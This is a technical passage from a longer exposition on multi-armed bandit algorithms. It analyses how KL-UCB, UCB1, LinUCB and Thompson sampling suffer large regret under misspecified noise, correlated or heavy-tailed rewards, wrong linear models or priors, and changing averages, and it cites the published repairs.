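The arm therefore only has to give low rewards during those few plays. With the normal rewards above and T = 10,000, z = 0.4 would require about 460 plays with low rewards, which has probability T⁻⁴. For z = 0, it takes 18 such plays, and the probability is T^(−1.44). For z = −1, it takes two plays with very low rewards, and the probability is T^(−1.14). Discrimination equivalence guarantees that some z brings the exponent as close to −1 as we like.

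Unusually high rewards from the worse arm can't cause a loss comparable to that from unusually low rewards on the better arm. If the worse arm looks too good, the algorithm keeps playing it and collecting evidence, so the arm would keep looking too good only if it produced a number of unusually high rewards proportional to T. Fan and Glynn proved that even in runs with a very large loss, the worse arm's observed average is almost always close to its true value. When an arm looks too bad, the algorithm rarely plays it again and so has few chances to correct its estimate.

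With 0/1 rewards we can follow the process almost round by round. After n plays that all returned 0, KL-UCB's index for the better arm (with c = 0) is 1 − t^(−1/n), which passes 0.5 only at round 2ⁿ. As long as the arm returns nothing but zeros, the algorithm therefore tries it at around rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, or about 13 times in 10,000 rounds. This ignores the worse arm's own bonus, which makes the visits rarer still. Each visit returns a 0 with probability 0.4, so the streak lasts until round T with probability

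0.4^(log₂ T) = T^(−1.32),

or about 1 in 190,000 at this horizon.

### Noise above the assumed level

Now suppose the algorithm assumes normal rewards with variance σ² when their true variance is σ₀². The assumed variance determines how quickly the algorithm gives up on an arm that looks bad. The true variance determines how often a good arm looks bad. Repeating the calculation with both variances multiplies the exponent by σ²/σ₀², and Fan and Glynn proved that the tail exponent of KL-UCB is exactly

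−σ²/σ₀².

The same holds for Thompson sampling with normal priors.

Suppose a loss of order T occurs with probability T^(−σ²/σ₀²), where σ² is the assumed variance and σ₀² is the true one. This adds about T^(1 − σ²/σ₀²) to the expected regret, so regret is no longer logarithmic if the exponent in the probability is above −1. If the true variance is twice the assumed one, expected regret grows at least roughly like √T. If it is four times as large, the rate is T^(3/4). A larger gap between the arms does not improve these rates.

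Someone who watched a few runs would probably notice nothing wrong, because the number of plays in a typical run still follows the assumed variance. In the normal example with doubled variance, a typical run of 10,000 rounds still loses about 46. As a rough estimate that ignores the factors the theorem leaves open, one run in 100 loses about 1,000, which adds 10 to the expected regret. Over 100 million rounds, a typical run loses 92, but one in 10,000 loses about 10 million, which adds 1,000 to the expected regret.

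Fan and Glynn stress that even the slightest underestimate of the variance makes regret eventually grow as a power of T rather than as ln T. But a small error may never matter in practice. If the true variance is 10% higher than the algorithm assumes, the growth rate is T^(1/11), which overtakes ln T only after about 5 × 10¹⁷ rounds. Underestimating the variance by a factor of two does matter, and it is an easy mistake to make when the variance is estimated from limited data.

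The simulations used two arms with average rewards of 0.1 and 0. The algorithm assumed a variance of 1, while the true variance σ₀² ranged from 1 to 4. The simulations ran each setting two million times to estimate how often the worse arm received at least 80% of the plays. The exponents approached −1/σ₀², as predicted.

The original example avoids misspecified noise because the mean of a 0/1 reward determines its variance, but correlation between rewards is still a danger.

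### Correlated rewards with the right distribution

The proof for UCB1 allows an arm's rewards to depend on earlier ones only if the earlier rewards don't change the expected value of the next one. Fan and Glynn examined what happens when they do. In their first model, each reward equals a constant, plus β times the previous reward from the same arm, plus fresh normal noise. β lies between 0 and 1 and is the correlation between successive rewards. Each reward on its own has the normal distribution and variance that the algorithm is designed for, but a poor reward makes the next one more likely to be poor.

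They proved that the tail exponent is at least

−(1 − β)/(1 + β).

For β = 0.5 this is −1/3, so expected regret grows at least roughly like T^(2/3). Over many plays, correlation multiplies the variance of an arm's observed average by (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 3 when β = 0.5, so the algorithm does about as badly as it would with independent rewards of three times the assumed variance. The theorem gives only a lower bound on the tail, but simulations with β from 0 to 0.9 suggest that the bound is tight.

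For 0/1 rewards, Fan and Glynn derived exact exponents for the case where each arm's rewards follow a Markov chain, so that the chance of a 1 depends only on the arm's previous reward. The table gives some of their values for KL-UCB. In every row the best arm gives a reward of 1 in 80% of plays, and in the first row its rewards are independent.

| Chance of a 1 after a 0 | Chance of a 1 after a 1 | Exponent, gap 0.10 | Exponent, gap 0.04 |
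|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.34 | −1.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.825 | −1.00 | −0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | −0.76 | −0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | −0.58 | −0.49 |

The correlation between successive rewards is the second column minus the first, which is only 0.25 in the third row. With a gap of 0.10, that is enough to make expected regret grow at least roughly as fast as T^0.24.

With a gap of 0.10, the exponent reaches −1 when the best arm's chance of a 1 after a 0 has fallen to 0.7, which is the second arm's average. The example with averages of 0.6 and 0.5 shows why. KL-UCB returns to an arm that has given only zeros at about rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the streak continues at each return with the probability that a 0 follows a 0. If that probability is above one half, the streak lasts until round T with probability greater than 1/T. Suppose the better arm gives a 1 with probability 0.4 after a 0 and 0.733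 after a 1, so that its average is still 0.6. The exponent is then log₂ 0.6, or about −0.74, and regret is no longer logarithmic.

Fan and Glynn assume, for simplicity, that an arm's reward process advances only when the learner plays it, so an arm left alone for 4,000 rounds resumes exactly where it stopped. This assumption matters a great deal, because if the arm kept changing in the meantime, as a market or a patient population would, widely spaced plays would be nearly independent and the streaks would be harder to sustain. The long-run averages are also constant in these models, and averages that drift raise a separate problem.

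### Widening the confidence bound

The repair is to explore more. Fan and Glynn replace the ln t in KL-UCB's index with (1 + b) ln t for some b > 0. For normal rewards, the bonus after n plays becomes

√(2σ²(1 + b) ln t / n),

which is wider by a factor of √(1 + b). If the noise is as assumed, the tail exponent for normal rewards changes from −1 to −(1 + b). In simulations with b = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, forty million runs each, the exponents came out close to −1.25, −1.5 and −1.75.

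If the true variance is σ₀², the exponent is −(1 + b)σ²/σ₀². When σ₀² = 2σ², restoring the exponent to −1 requires (1 + b)/2 = 1, so b = 1 and the bonus must be about 41% wider. Widening the bonus multiplies expected regret by 1 + b, to leading order. In the normal example, expected regret rises from 46 to 92 over 10,000 rounds.

The extra exploration is wasted only if the original assumption about the noise was right. For normal rewards, multiplying the exploration term by 1 + b is the same as assuming a variance of (1 + b)σ². If the variance really is double σ², the Lai–Robbins bound is also 92, so none of the extra exploration is wasted.

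UCB1 already includes such a margin. Its bonus of √(2 ln t / n) is what the formula gives for a standard deviation of 0.5 and b = 3. This oversized bonus, which looked like a defect in the previous section, makes the leading regret in the normal example about 184 instead of 46, but it also lets UCB1 handle four times the variance.

Fan and Glynn proved that the widened bound keeps expected regret logarithmic for independent rewards with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance (1 + b)σ². Their proof requires a slightly larger exploration term, (1 + b) ln(1 + t ln² t). They have a similar result for rewards that follow a finite Markov chain, if the correlation is not too strong for the chosen b. For the normal model with coefficient β, they have only simulations, where setting 1 + b to 1.1(1 + β)/(1 − β) brought the exponent to about −1.1. For β = 0.5, this rule gives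 b = 2.3, which more than triples regret.

Reducing the risk of very large regret raises the lowest expected regret that any algorithm can achieve. Suppose that in every environment of a class, an algorithm with K arms plays each worse arm in more than T/K rounds with probability at most about e^(−f(T)). Fan and Glynn proved that its expected number of plays of each worse arm is then at least about f(T) divided by the divergence in the Lai–Robbins formula. Setting f(T) = ln T gives the original bound. Squaring the small probability e^(−f(T)) doubles f(T) and therefore doubles the minimum regret.

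### Without a known limit on the noise

Choosing b requires some idea of how noisy the rewards might be. Ashutosh, Nair, Kagrecha and colleagues (2021), in *Bandit algorithms: Letting go of logarithmic regret for statistical robustness*, studied what algorithms can achieve without that knowledge. They considered several broad classes, such as all bounded rewards with no stated limit on their range, and all rewards whose tails are at most as heavy as those of some normal distribution. They proved that on each of these classes, any consistent algorithm's regret divided by ln T goes to infinity in every environment.

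The proof shows that the divergence in the Lai–Robbins formula can be made arbitrarily small. Suppose the worse arm returns 0 or 1 with an average of 0.5. In an altered world it does the same, except that once in a thousand plays it returns 200. Its average is then about 0.7, which makes it the best arm, but each ordinary reward shifts the log odds between the two worlds by only 0.001. At T = 10,000 the formula requires about 9,200 plays of this arm, compared with 451 when rewards cannot exceed 1. If the rare reward is 200,000 and comes once in a million plays, the formula requires 9.2 million. If the rare reward can be any size, no multiple of ln T is enough.

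The learner doesn't need to know the variance if it knows that the rewards are normal. Rare jackpots are then impossible, and the divergence stays positive even when both the averages and the variances are unknown. By a formula that Fan and Glynn give for this case, the minimum in the normal example rises only from about 460 plays to 470. The tail exponent is again −1. However, real rewards seldom come with a guarantee of either the distribution's shape or its variance.

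Ashutosh and colleagues also give a rule for learners that know neither. It uses the bonus √(f(t) ln t / n), where f grows without limit but more slowly than any power of t, as ln t does. Eventually f(t) exceeds what the noise level requires. From then on, regret is at most about 4 f(t) ln t / Δ for each worse arm, which is only slightly worse than logarithmic.

The proof requires f(t) to exceed eight times the variance, which can take a very long time. With f(t) = ln t, it happens by round 8 if the standard deviation is 0.5, but only after about 3,000 rounds if it is 1 and about 8 × 10¹³ rounds if it is 2. Even in the easy case, the bound at T = 10,000 is about 3,400 in the example, where regret cannot exceed 1,000. A learner with a rough guess of the variance can add eight times that guess to f. This gives early protection if the guess is about right and preserves the long-run guarantee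 if it is wrong. In an experiment where the better arm had a standard deviation of 10 and the guess was 8, this version had lower regret than the one without a guess.

### Making large losses exponentially rare

A learner whose regret is allowed to grow like a power of T can make very large losses much less likely. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, proved that under a consistent algorithm the probability of a loss proportional to T cannot fall as fast as exp(−T^β) for any β > 0. They also gave an algorithm that is not consistent, whose worst-case regret is of order √(T ln T) for two arms, close to the best possible, and whose probability of losing a fixed fraction of T is at most about exp(−c√T) for some constant c.

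The algorithm explores more than UCB early on and less near the end. A sequel, *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023), quantifies the trade-off between regret in each fixed environment and the probability of a large loss. In effect, it multiplies the exploration term by T^β, where the repair above used a constant 1 + b. The learner then cannot abandon the better arm until that arm has done badly for about T^β plays, and the probability of such a stretch is exponentially small in T^β. But the learner also needs about T^β plays, times a logarithm, to dismiss an arm that really is worse, which adds to its regret. The paper proves that this trade-off is the best achievable, because if regret in each fixed environment stays near T^β, the probability of a large loss cannot fall faster than about exp(−T^β).

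A learner can achieve that rate only if it knows the horizon. Otherwise, the lowest achievable probability of losing more than x is about exp(−x^β), which is much larger for moderate x, because a learner that may have to stop soon must explore less early on.

With β > 0, an error in the assumed variance changes only the constants in these bounds, because T^β eventually exceeds any fixed ratio between the true and the assumed variance. Simchi-Levi and colleagues conclude that the error does little harm. But when β is small, T^β can take many rounds to exceed that ratio. T^0.1 is only about 2.5 at 10,000 rounds and 4 at a million. With β = 0.5, T^β is already 100 at 10,000 rounds, but regret then grows like √T even in easy problems where UCB's regret would be logarithmic.

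### Heavy-tailed rewards

Nearly all of these results assume that extreme rewards are exponentially rare. Insurance claims and investment returns often violate this assumption, so a single huge value can dominate an arm's observed average for a long time. Widening the bonus by a constant factor doesn't fix this, because the average is an unreliable estimate.

Two other estimates of the mean are less sensitive to extreme rewards. A truncated mean counts every reward beyond some cut-off as zero, which introduces a small bias but removes the influence of the extremes. A median of means splits the rewards into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages, so one extreme value can distort only one group's average. As Ashutosh and colleagues recount, Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi showed in 2013 that a truncated mean gives logarithmic regret even for heavy-tailed rewards.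 But their algorithm must be given a bound on some moment of the rewards, such as the average of their squares.

Ashutosh and colleagues do without that knowledge by letting the cut-off grow slowly with time. Their algorithm is consistent for every reward distribution with a finite moment of some order above 1, which excludes only rather pathological cases. But the guarantee is almost useless at realistic horizons. For a gap of 0.1, their regret bound applies only once the cut-off exceeds e²⁰, or about 485 million. If the cut-off is ln² t, that takes more than e^22,000 rounds.

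Krishnamurthy's unifying theorem of December 2025 also gives logarithmic regret for heavy-tailed rewards if a truncated mean or a median of means meets the theorem's condition on estimation errors. Krishnamurthy describes recent methods of this kind as needing no prior knowledge of how heavy the tails are. This can't be true for all heavy-tailed rewards, because it would contradict the theorem of Ashutosh and colleagues. The confidence radius contains constants that depend on assumptions about the moments or the truncation, and an algorithm that doesn't know them can't compute its bonus. The learner can therefore get logarithmic regret only if it knows such constants or can rule out enough distributions in some other way.

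## A wrong reward model or a wrong prior

UCB estimates every arm's average separately, so its regret can be large when there are many arms. With 10,000 arms, its worst-case regret of order √(KT) is no smaller than T until round 10,000, when it has had time to try each arm about once. A learner can do much better if the arms resemble one another in known ways. For example, readers' responses to one football article are evidence of how much other football articles will appeal to them. To use such resemblances, the learner needs a model of how they affect rewards, and that model may be wrong.

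### Rewards as a linear function of features

The most common model describes each arm a by d known numbers, its features, and assumes that its average reward is

μₐ = ⟨a, θ⟩ = a₁θ₁ + … + a_dθ_d.

The weights θ are unknown but the same for every arm, so the learner has to estimate d numbers instead of K. In news recommendation, d is typically in the hundreds and the number of articles is a hundred or a thousand times larger (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, 2017).

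LinUCB and OFUL, two nearly identical algorithms, apply optimism to this model. They fit an estimate θ̂ to past rewards by regularised least squares and compute the matrix G = I + Σ xxᵀ, where the sum runs over past rounds and x holds the features of the arm played. With high probability, the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around θ̂. It is narrow in directions that past plays have covered well and wide in the others. The algorithm plays the arm with the highest average reward that any weights in the ellipsoid would give it, which is the arm with the highest index

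⟨a, θ̂⟩ + β√(aᵀG⁻¹a).

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) analyses a version with β = 1 + √(2 ln T + d ln(1 + T/d)). If each arm had its own feature, the square root that β multiplies would be 1/√(1 + n) after n plays of the arm, much as in an ordinary UCB index. When the linear model is exact, regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of arms.

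### A confident mistake

In the example with averages of 0.6 and 0.5, suppose the arms have one feature, equal to 0.9 for the first arm and 1 for the second. The model then predicts averages of 0.9θ and θ. No θ fits both arms. The closest value, about 0.579, gives predictions of 0.521 and 0.579, each off by 0.079.

LinUCB plays the second arm in every round because that arm's index is θ̂ + β/√G and the first arm's index is 0.9 times as large. (Both are positive, because the rewards are never negative.) Over 10,000 rounds the regret is 1,000, the maximum possible.

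The learner's data show no sign of the error, because its estimate settles near 0.5, the correct average for the only arm it plays. For the first arm it predicts 0.45, with an upper confidence limit of 0.506 after 10,000 rounds. The true average of 0.6 is well above this limit, and more plays of the second arm only narrow the interval, because the bonus allows for noise in the rewards but not for an error in the model.

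Ghosh and colleagues describe a similar case with features of 1 and 2, although their proof assumes that the algorithm begins with a long run of plays on the worse arm. They also proved, more generally, that if an algorithm's regret is of order d√T, up to logarithms, on every linear problem, then its regret grows in proportion to T on some problem where a single arm departs from the linear model.

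The proof starts from an exactly linear problem with about √T arms. An algorithm with low regret can make only about √T wrong plays in total, so it plays some worse arm only a few times, however long the horizon. The proof then raises that arm's average until it is the best. The algorithm plays the arm too rarely to detect the change, so with a probability that does not shrink as T grows, it continues as before and loses a constant amount per round. Ordinary UCB has worst-case regret of order T^(3/4), up to logarithms, with the same number of arms. The linear algorithm gets lower regret on the linear problem by not checking arms that the model rules out.

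### How a small error becomes a larger loss

Suppose some weights θ predict every arm's average to within ε. The agent can still lose more than about ε per round, because the errors can add up. Imagine 100 features and 100 arms, where each arm has a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Another arm has all its features equal to 0.1, so the linear model predicts its average as a tenth of the sum of the other 100 averages. If each of those averages is 0.01 higher than θ predicts, a prediction based on them is too high by 0.1 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.1 for the last arm. With d features, an error of ε can grow to about ε√d in this way.

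Playing the last arm would expose the mistake, but a learner with very many arms can't check them all. Lattimore and colleagues show that no algorithm avoids the problem. Their construction works because a space with moderately many dimensions contains a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions.

With 2,764 features, for example, a million arms can have unit feature vectors whose pairwise inner products are all at most 0.2 in absolute value. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.1 and the others always give 0. A linear model with θ equal to 0.1 times the good arm's feature vector predicts 0.1 for that arm and at most 0.02 in absolute value for any other, so it is accurate to within ε = 0.02 everywhere. But every other arm returns exactly 0, so trying those arms gives the learner no clue to where the good one is. In 10,000 rounds the learner can try only 1% of the arms, so it will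 probably lose 0.1 per round, or 5ε, for the whole horizon.

In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) had found this difficulty for learners that make a series of choices before receiving a reward. Their problem is a binary tree with H levels, in which one leaf gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. The features predict the value of every choice under every policy to within δ. Even so, to find a policy within 1/2 of the best with probability 0.9, a learner needs on the order of min(|S|, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16)) attempts, where |S| is the number of positions in the tree.

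Du and colleagues argue that such cases are not pathological, since almost any random choice of features produces one. They are right about the features, but the rewards are still very unusual. Only one option has any value, which would make the environment hard for any method.

Errors don't grow like this in ordinary prediction. When someone fits a linear model to n randomly drawn examples and tests it on more examples from the same source, the average squared error is of order d/n + ε², with no factor of d on the second term. A bandit learner instead picks the arm with the highest prediction, which is often an arm whose prediction is too high.

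### The price of misspecification

Lattimore and colleagues also give an algorithm that does nearly as well as the lower bound permits. It works in phases. In each phase it selects a small set of arms whose features span the remaining possibilities well, plays them in fixed proportions, fits the weights and discards every arm with a prediction far below the best. The next phase is twice as long. For K arms, its regret is at most a constant times

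√(dT ln(KT)) + εT√d ln T.

The second term is proportional to T, so the average loss per round need not go to zero. At first, though, this term does no noticeable harm, because the first term is larger until about round 1/ε² (ignoring logarithms), which is round 10,000 if ε = 0.01.

A wrong model can also be better than none for a long time. With 10,000 arms, 100 features and ε = 0.01, the second term adds about 0.1 per round, and its total exceeds UCB's √(KT) only after roughly a million rounds. Over shorter horizons, the linear model gives the better guarantee.

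These bounds assume that the same arms are available in every round. In a contextual bandit problem, the learner first sees a context, such as a description of the current user, and the features of its options depend on that context. LinUCB can then lose far more than ε√d per round. In Lattimore and colleagues' counterexample, the true weights are (1/2, −1/2). During the first half of the rounds, the learner has only one option per round, with features that alternate between (ε, 0) and (0, ε). The linear rewards would be ε/2 and −ε/2, but an error of size ε reverses their signs, so the learner's estimate approaches (−1/2, 1/2).

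In the second half, the options are (2, 1), which gives a reward of 1/2, and (0, 0), which gives 0. LinUCB predicts a reward of about −1/2 for (2, 1) and, if the horizon is long enough, chooses (0, 0) every time. With ε = 0.1 and a million rounds, it loses 1/2 in each of the last 500,000 rounds, a total of 250,000. With a smaller ε, the same thing happens over a longer horizon. The error is small in absolute terms but twice as large as the rewards in the first half, and LinUCB extrapolates from those rewards to options with features twenty times as large.

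The repair adds a second bonus, ε Σ|aᵀG⁻¹x|, to each arm's index, where the sum runs over the arms played so far. Errors of size ε could have shifted the prediction by at most this amount. In the counterexample, the bonus adds about 3 to the index of (2, 1), more than enough for the learner to try that arm. Regret falls to order d√T ln T + εT√(d ln T), but the learner has to know ε.

### Conditions that limit the harm

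An error that is small relative to the gaps does no lasting harm. If every gap exceeds 2ε(1 + 2√d), the proof for the phased algorithm implies that, with high probability, the algorithm keeps the best arm and eventually discards all the others. With eight features and a smallest gap of 0.1, an error of up to 0.0075 satisfies this condition.

Larger model errors are tolerable if they are smaller for arms with smaller gaps. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) notes that several earlier methods for misspecified models have regret bounds proportional to T. Krishnamurthy sketches a proof that regret is logarithmic when each arm's error is at most c times its gap Δₐ, for some c below 1/2. The best arm's gap is zero, so the model must predict its average reward exactly. In the two-arm example, features of 0.9 and 0.8 would meet the condition, because θ = 2/3 predicts 0.6 for the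 first arm, which is exact, and 0.533 for the second, which is off by 0.033 when the limit is 0.05. LinUCB would then play the better arm in every round. A learner can't verify the condition beforehand without knowing which arm is best.

The learner can test the model instead. Ghosh and colleagues propose playing d + 1 arms a fixed number of times each, fitting the weights to the first d arms, and using them to predict the last arm's average reward. If the prediction agrees with the observed average, the learner continues with OFUL, and otherwise it switches to UCB. They tried this on web-search data from Yahoo, which they grouped into 500 arms with 50 features. A linear fit was off by 0.15 on average, compared with an average reward of 1.13. With 70 plays per arm, the test detected the misfit and the learner avoided OFUL's high regret, but with 10 plays it did not. The test also works only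 if the errors are spread over most arms, so it would usually miss a single exceptional arm like the one in their own theorem.

Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, handle an unknown ε without trying to estimate it. They start from SquareCB, a method that *Beyond UCB* (2020) had extended to misspecified models. It plays an arm less often the further its predicted reward falls below the best, but never stops playing it altogether. A larger assumed error calls for more exploration. Foster and colleagues run several copies of a generalised version, and an aggregation scheme learns which of them to follow. For linear models, regret is of order

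d√T ln T + ε_T √d T.

Here ε_T is the root mean square, over rounds, of the model's largest error in each round. If a model is exact in 99% of rounds and off by 0.5 in the rest, the worst-case error is 0.5 but ε_T is only 0.05. Adapting to the error does not remove the loss it causes, so the second term is still proportional to T.

Adding features to the model usually reduces ε, but the possible loss of ε√d per round shrinks only if ε falls faster than 1/√d. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) gives natural reward functions for which ε goes to zero as features are added, but a reasonable algorithm's loss per round does not. Simple methods that divide the options into a grid do bring the loss to zero on the same problem, so the failure comes from how the algorithm uses the linear approximation.

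Another option is to use a weaker benchmark. Some algorithms require no assumptions about how features determine rewards, and their regret is measured only against the best policy in a chosen class. Foster and colleagues point out that this is a different guarantee, because the best policy in the class may do much worse than the informed agent.

### Thompson sampling with only wrong models

Thompson sampling can also settle on the worse arm when its prior excludes the true model. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies the long-run behaviour of Thompson sampling with two arms. The outcome depends on which model gains support when the learner plays each arm.

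Suppose the learner considers two models of the example. Model A predicts average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 for the two arms, and model B predicts 0.4 and 0.5. Each model's prediction is correct for the arm it recommends and too low for the other. Playing the first arm produces evidence for A, which leads the learner to play that arm more, and the same happens with the second arm and B. The learner eventually settles on one arm, and early luck determines which. The 2026 paper calls this case self-confirming.

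In the self-defeating case, playing the arm that a model ranks higher produces evidence against that model. Suppose model A predicts mean rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 for the two arms, model B predicts 0.6 and 0.8, and each overestimates the arm it ranks higher. The learner then switches between the arms forever. In the long run the evidence for the two models must balance, which happens when the second arm gets about 58% of the plays. The resulting regret is about 0.058 per round.

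### A prior that gives the truth too little weight

If the prior gives the true model some probability p, however small, Thompson sampling can recover. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, analyzed the regret with two arms and two candidate models. They showed that worst-case regret is of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1, with matching lower bounds. At T = 10,000, ignoring constants, this is 1,000 for p = 0.01 and 10 for p = 0.99.

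In the hard case for a small p, the second arm has mean reward 1/2 under both models, so only plays of the first arm are informative. The first arm has mean reward 1/2 + Δ under the true model and 1/2 − Δ under the other. Thompson sampling initially plays the first arm in a fraction p of rounds. It needs about 1/Δ² such plays to tell the models apart, which takes about 1/(pΔ²) rounds. Each round adds about Δ to the regret, for a total of about 1/(pΔ). Regret also cannot exceed ΔT. The two bounds are equal when Δ = 1/√(pT), and both are then √(T/p).

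The upper bound relies on how Bayesian updating changes q, the posterior probability of the true model. Whichever arm the learner plays, the expected value of 1/q after the next reward equals the current value of 1/q. The chance that q ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is therefore at most one in ten.

For any fixed p, the loss per round still goes to zero. But if p is as small as 1/T, then √(T/p) equals T. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) stresses that the usual guarantees for Thompson sampling assume a diffuse prior, and that its loss per round may not go to zero under the worst combination of prior and environment.

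Long-run guarantees say little about a site that can make ten recommendations before a visitor leaves. For such cases, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compared Thompson sampling under a wrong prior with Thompson sampling under the prior from which nature actually draws the environment. They measured the difference between the priors by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. If this distance is v and the arms' averages never differ by more than B, the wrong prior changes expected reward over T rounds by at most

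2T²vB.

One factor of T arises because the wrong prior can change the choice in any round, with probability of order v. The other arises because one changed choice can affect every later round. Simchowitz and colleagues report that this rate is the best possible for the worst priors, up to a constant.

With v = 0.01 and B = 0.1, the bound over 10 rounds is 0.2, while the learner could lose at most 1. At 50 rounds the bound reaches 5, which is also the most the learner could lose, so from then on it gives no information. The bound therefore complements Liu and Li's result, which becomes useful only once the learner has had time to correct its prior.

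### A comparison on 500 datasets

Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, tested contextual algorithms on more than 500 datasets, most of them for classification. Each algorithm received an example, chose a label and then received the loss for that label only. The methods included RegCB, a confidence-based method that has LinUCB as a special case, and a greedy method that always chose the label with the best prediction. Cover-NU maintained several policies and encouraged them to differ.

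For each other algorithm, the table shows the number of datasets on which RegCB did significantly better minus the number on which it did significantly worse. The encoding is the pair of numbers used as the losses for a right and a wrong label.

| Settings | Encoding | RegCB against greedy | RegCB against Cover-NU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 330 datasets | −1/0 | +7 | +26 |
| Fixed, 330 datasets | 0/1 | +64 | +45 |
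| Tuned for each dataset, 530 datasets | −1/0 | +30 | −37 |
| Tuned for each dataset, 530 datasets | 0/1 | +124 | −11 |

With fixed settings, RegCB was the best method overall, and greedy came a close second under the −1/0 encoding. Greedy's result is surprising because a greedy learner with two arms can abandon the better one after a single bad reward. Bietti and colleagues suggest that greedy still explores when contexts vary, since different users lead it to try different options. But its second place depended on the encoding and the fixed settings. When the researchers tuned every method for each dataset, Cover-NU did best and greedy fell well behind, possibly because it had fewer settings to tune.

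Bietti and colleagues warn that confidence-based methods make strong modelling assumptions and "can have an uncontrolled regret when the assumptions fail". Perhaps for this reason, both RegCB and greedy did much worse than Cover-NU on some datasets. Still, RegCB's overall record suggests that linear models were good enough for most of these problems. The researchers also shuffled each dataset, which favoured RegCB by removing any change in the rewards over time.

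## Rewards whose averages change over time

An old reward is useful evidence about an arm only while the arm's average stays the same. In many applications the average changes. For example, radio channels fill up and empty again while a user looks for a free one, and readers tire of a news story. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) studies arms whose averages stay constant for a while and then jump, at times that the learner does not know and cannot influence.

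Dynamic regret is the learner's shortfall against an agent that plays the best arm in each round. This standard is demanding and disputed. In the example with averages of 0.6 and 0.5, dynamic regret equals ordinary regret as long as the averages stay fixed. If the second arm's average rises to 0.7 for 1,000 rounds, the informed agent switches to that arm for those rounds, and a learner that stays with the first arm falls behind by 0.1 per round on average, or 100 in total.

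### The price of rarely trying the worse arm

Garivier and Moulines proved that a learner with very low regret under constant averages must have high regret under some pattern of changes. In the example, a learner that attains the Lai–Robbins bound plays the worse arm about 900 times over 100 million rounds, for a regret of 90. If we divide these rounds into 80 blocks of 1.25 million each, there is at least one block in which the learner is expected to play the worse arm no more than about 11.3 times.

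In a changed version of this world, the second arm's average rises to 0.7 in that block only. As in the Lai–Robbins argument, only plays of the second arm provide evidence about which world the agent is in. Here 11.3 plays shift the log odds by D = 11.3 · kl(0.5, 0.7) = 0.98 on average. For any event, the probability that it happens in one world plus the probability that it doesn't happen in the other is at least e^(−D)/2 = 0.187.

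We can apply this to the event that the learner plays the second arm in at least half of the block. In the unchanged world this almost never happens, because it requires 625,000 plays and the expected number is 11.3. So in the changed world, the learner plays the second arm in less than half of the block with probability at least about 0.187. When this happens, it loses 0.1 in at least 625,000 rounds. Its expected regret is therefore at least about 11,700, compared with 90 if nothing changes.

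For other horizons, the number of blocks grows in proportion to the number of plays of the worse arm, which is of order ln T. Each block's length is then of order T/ln T, and so is the regret. More generally, Garivier and Moulines showed that regret with changes is at least a constant times T divided by the regret without them. The product of the two regrets is therefore at least of order T, so at least one of them is of order √T or more. This bound holds even if the gaps stay large, unlike the √T bound for constant averages.

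Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook gives a version with an explicit constant, and *Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Stationary Means* (Jones, Brennan and colleagues, 2021) sets out its proof. It covers two arms with normal noise of variance 1 and any policy whose regret R under constant averages is sublinear. For large enough T, the policy has regret of at least T/(22R) on some problem whose averages change at most twice, even though the two averages differ by at least the original gap in every round. With a gap of 0.1, the lowest achievable R under this noise is about 20 ln T.

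| Horizon T | Regret without changes, 20 ln T | Lower bound with two changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 184 | 2.5 |
| 1 million | 276 | 164 |
| 100 million | 368 | 12,300 |
| 10 billion | 461 | 987,000 |

The bound exceeds the regret with unchanging averages only after about 1.8 million rounds, so it is not a concern on shorter horizons. However, the common algorithms have a second weakness that harms their performance much sooner.

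### Averages that resist new evidence

Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, point out that rare sampling is not the only problem, because an average of many old rewards also moves slowly when new ones arrive. They use this to prove that a single change can make regret grow in proportion to T for several standard methods, regardless of tuning.

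The simplest strategy is explore-then-commit, which plays each arm m times and then stays with the better one. If the arms swap as soon as it commits, it can lose T − m. ε-greedy never stops exploring, but its worst-case loss is still at least T/8, or 1,250 over 10,000 rounds. If ε is small, the damaging change comes right after the first few plays, because the learner then takes a long time to try the arm that has improved. If ε is larger, the change comes midway, when it takes many new plays to reverse the old averages.

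UCB can get stuck on the worse arm after rewards change. In one of Mendelson and Tadmor's cases, both arms return exactly 0 for the first 190 rounds, after which arm A returns 1 and arm B returns 0.38. UCB stays with B. UCB1 fails in the same way over 10,000 rounds if the zeros last for 260. Each arm then has 130 plays and an average of 0, so the next arm is chosen at random. If it is B, its average starts to climb towards 0.38. Arm A's index consists only of its bonus, which never exceeds √(2 ln 10,000 / 130) = 0.376 within the horizon, and B's index stays above it throughout. The learner therefore never tries A again, though one more play of A would begin to correct the mistake, and it loses 0.62 per round, about 6,000 in total.

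Restarting the algorithm occasionally discards the old averages, but it can increase regret when the true averages don't change. Mendelson and Tadmor proved that any algorithm with d restarts has a regret of at least √(KdT)/20 on some problem with fixed averages. For two arms, 10,000 rounds and 100 restarts, this bound is about 71, ten times the corresponding bound without restarts.

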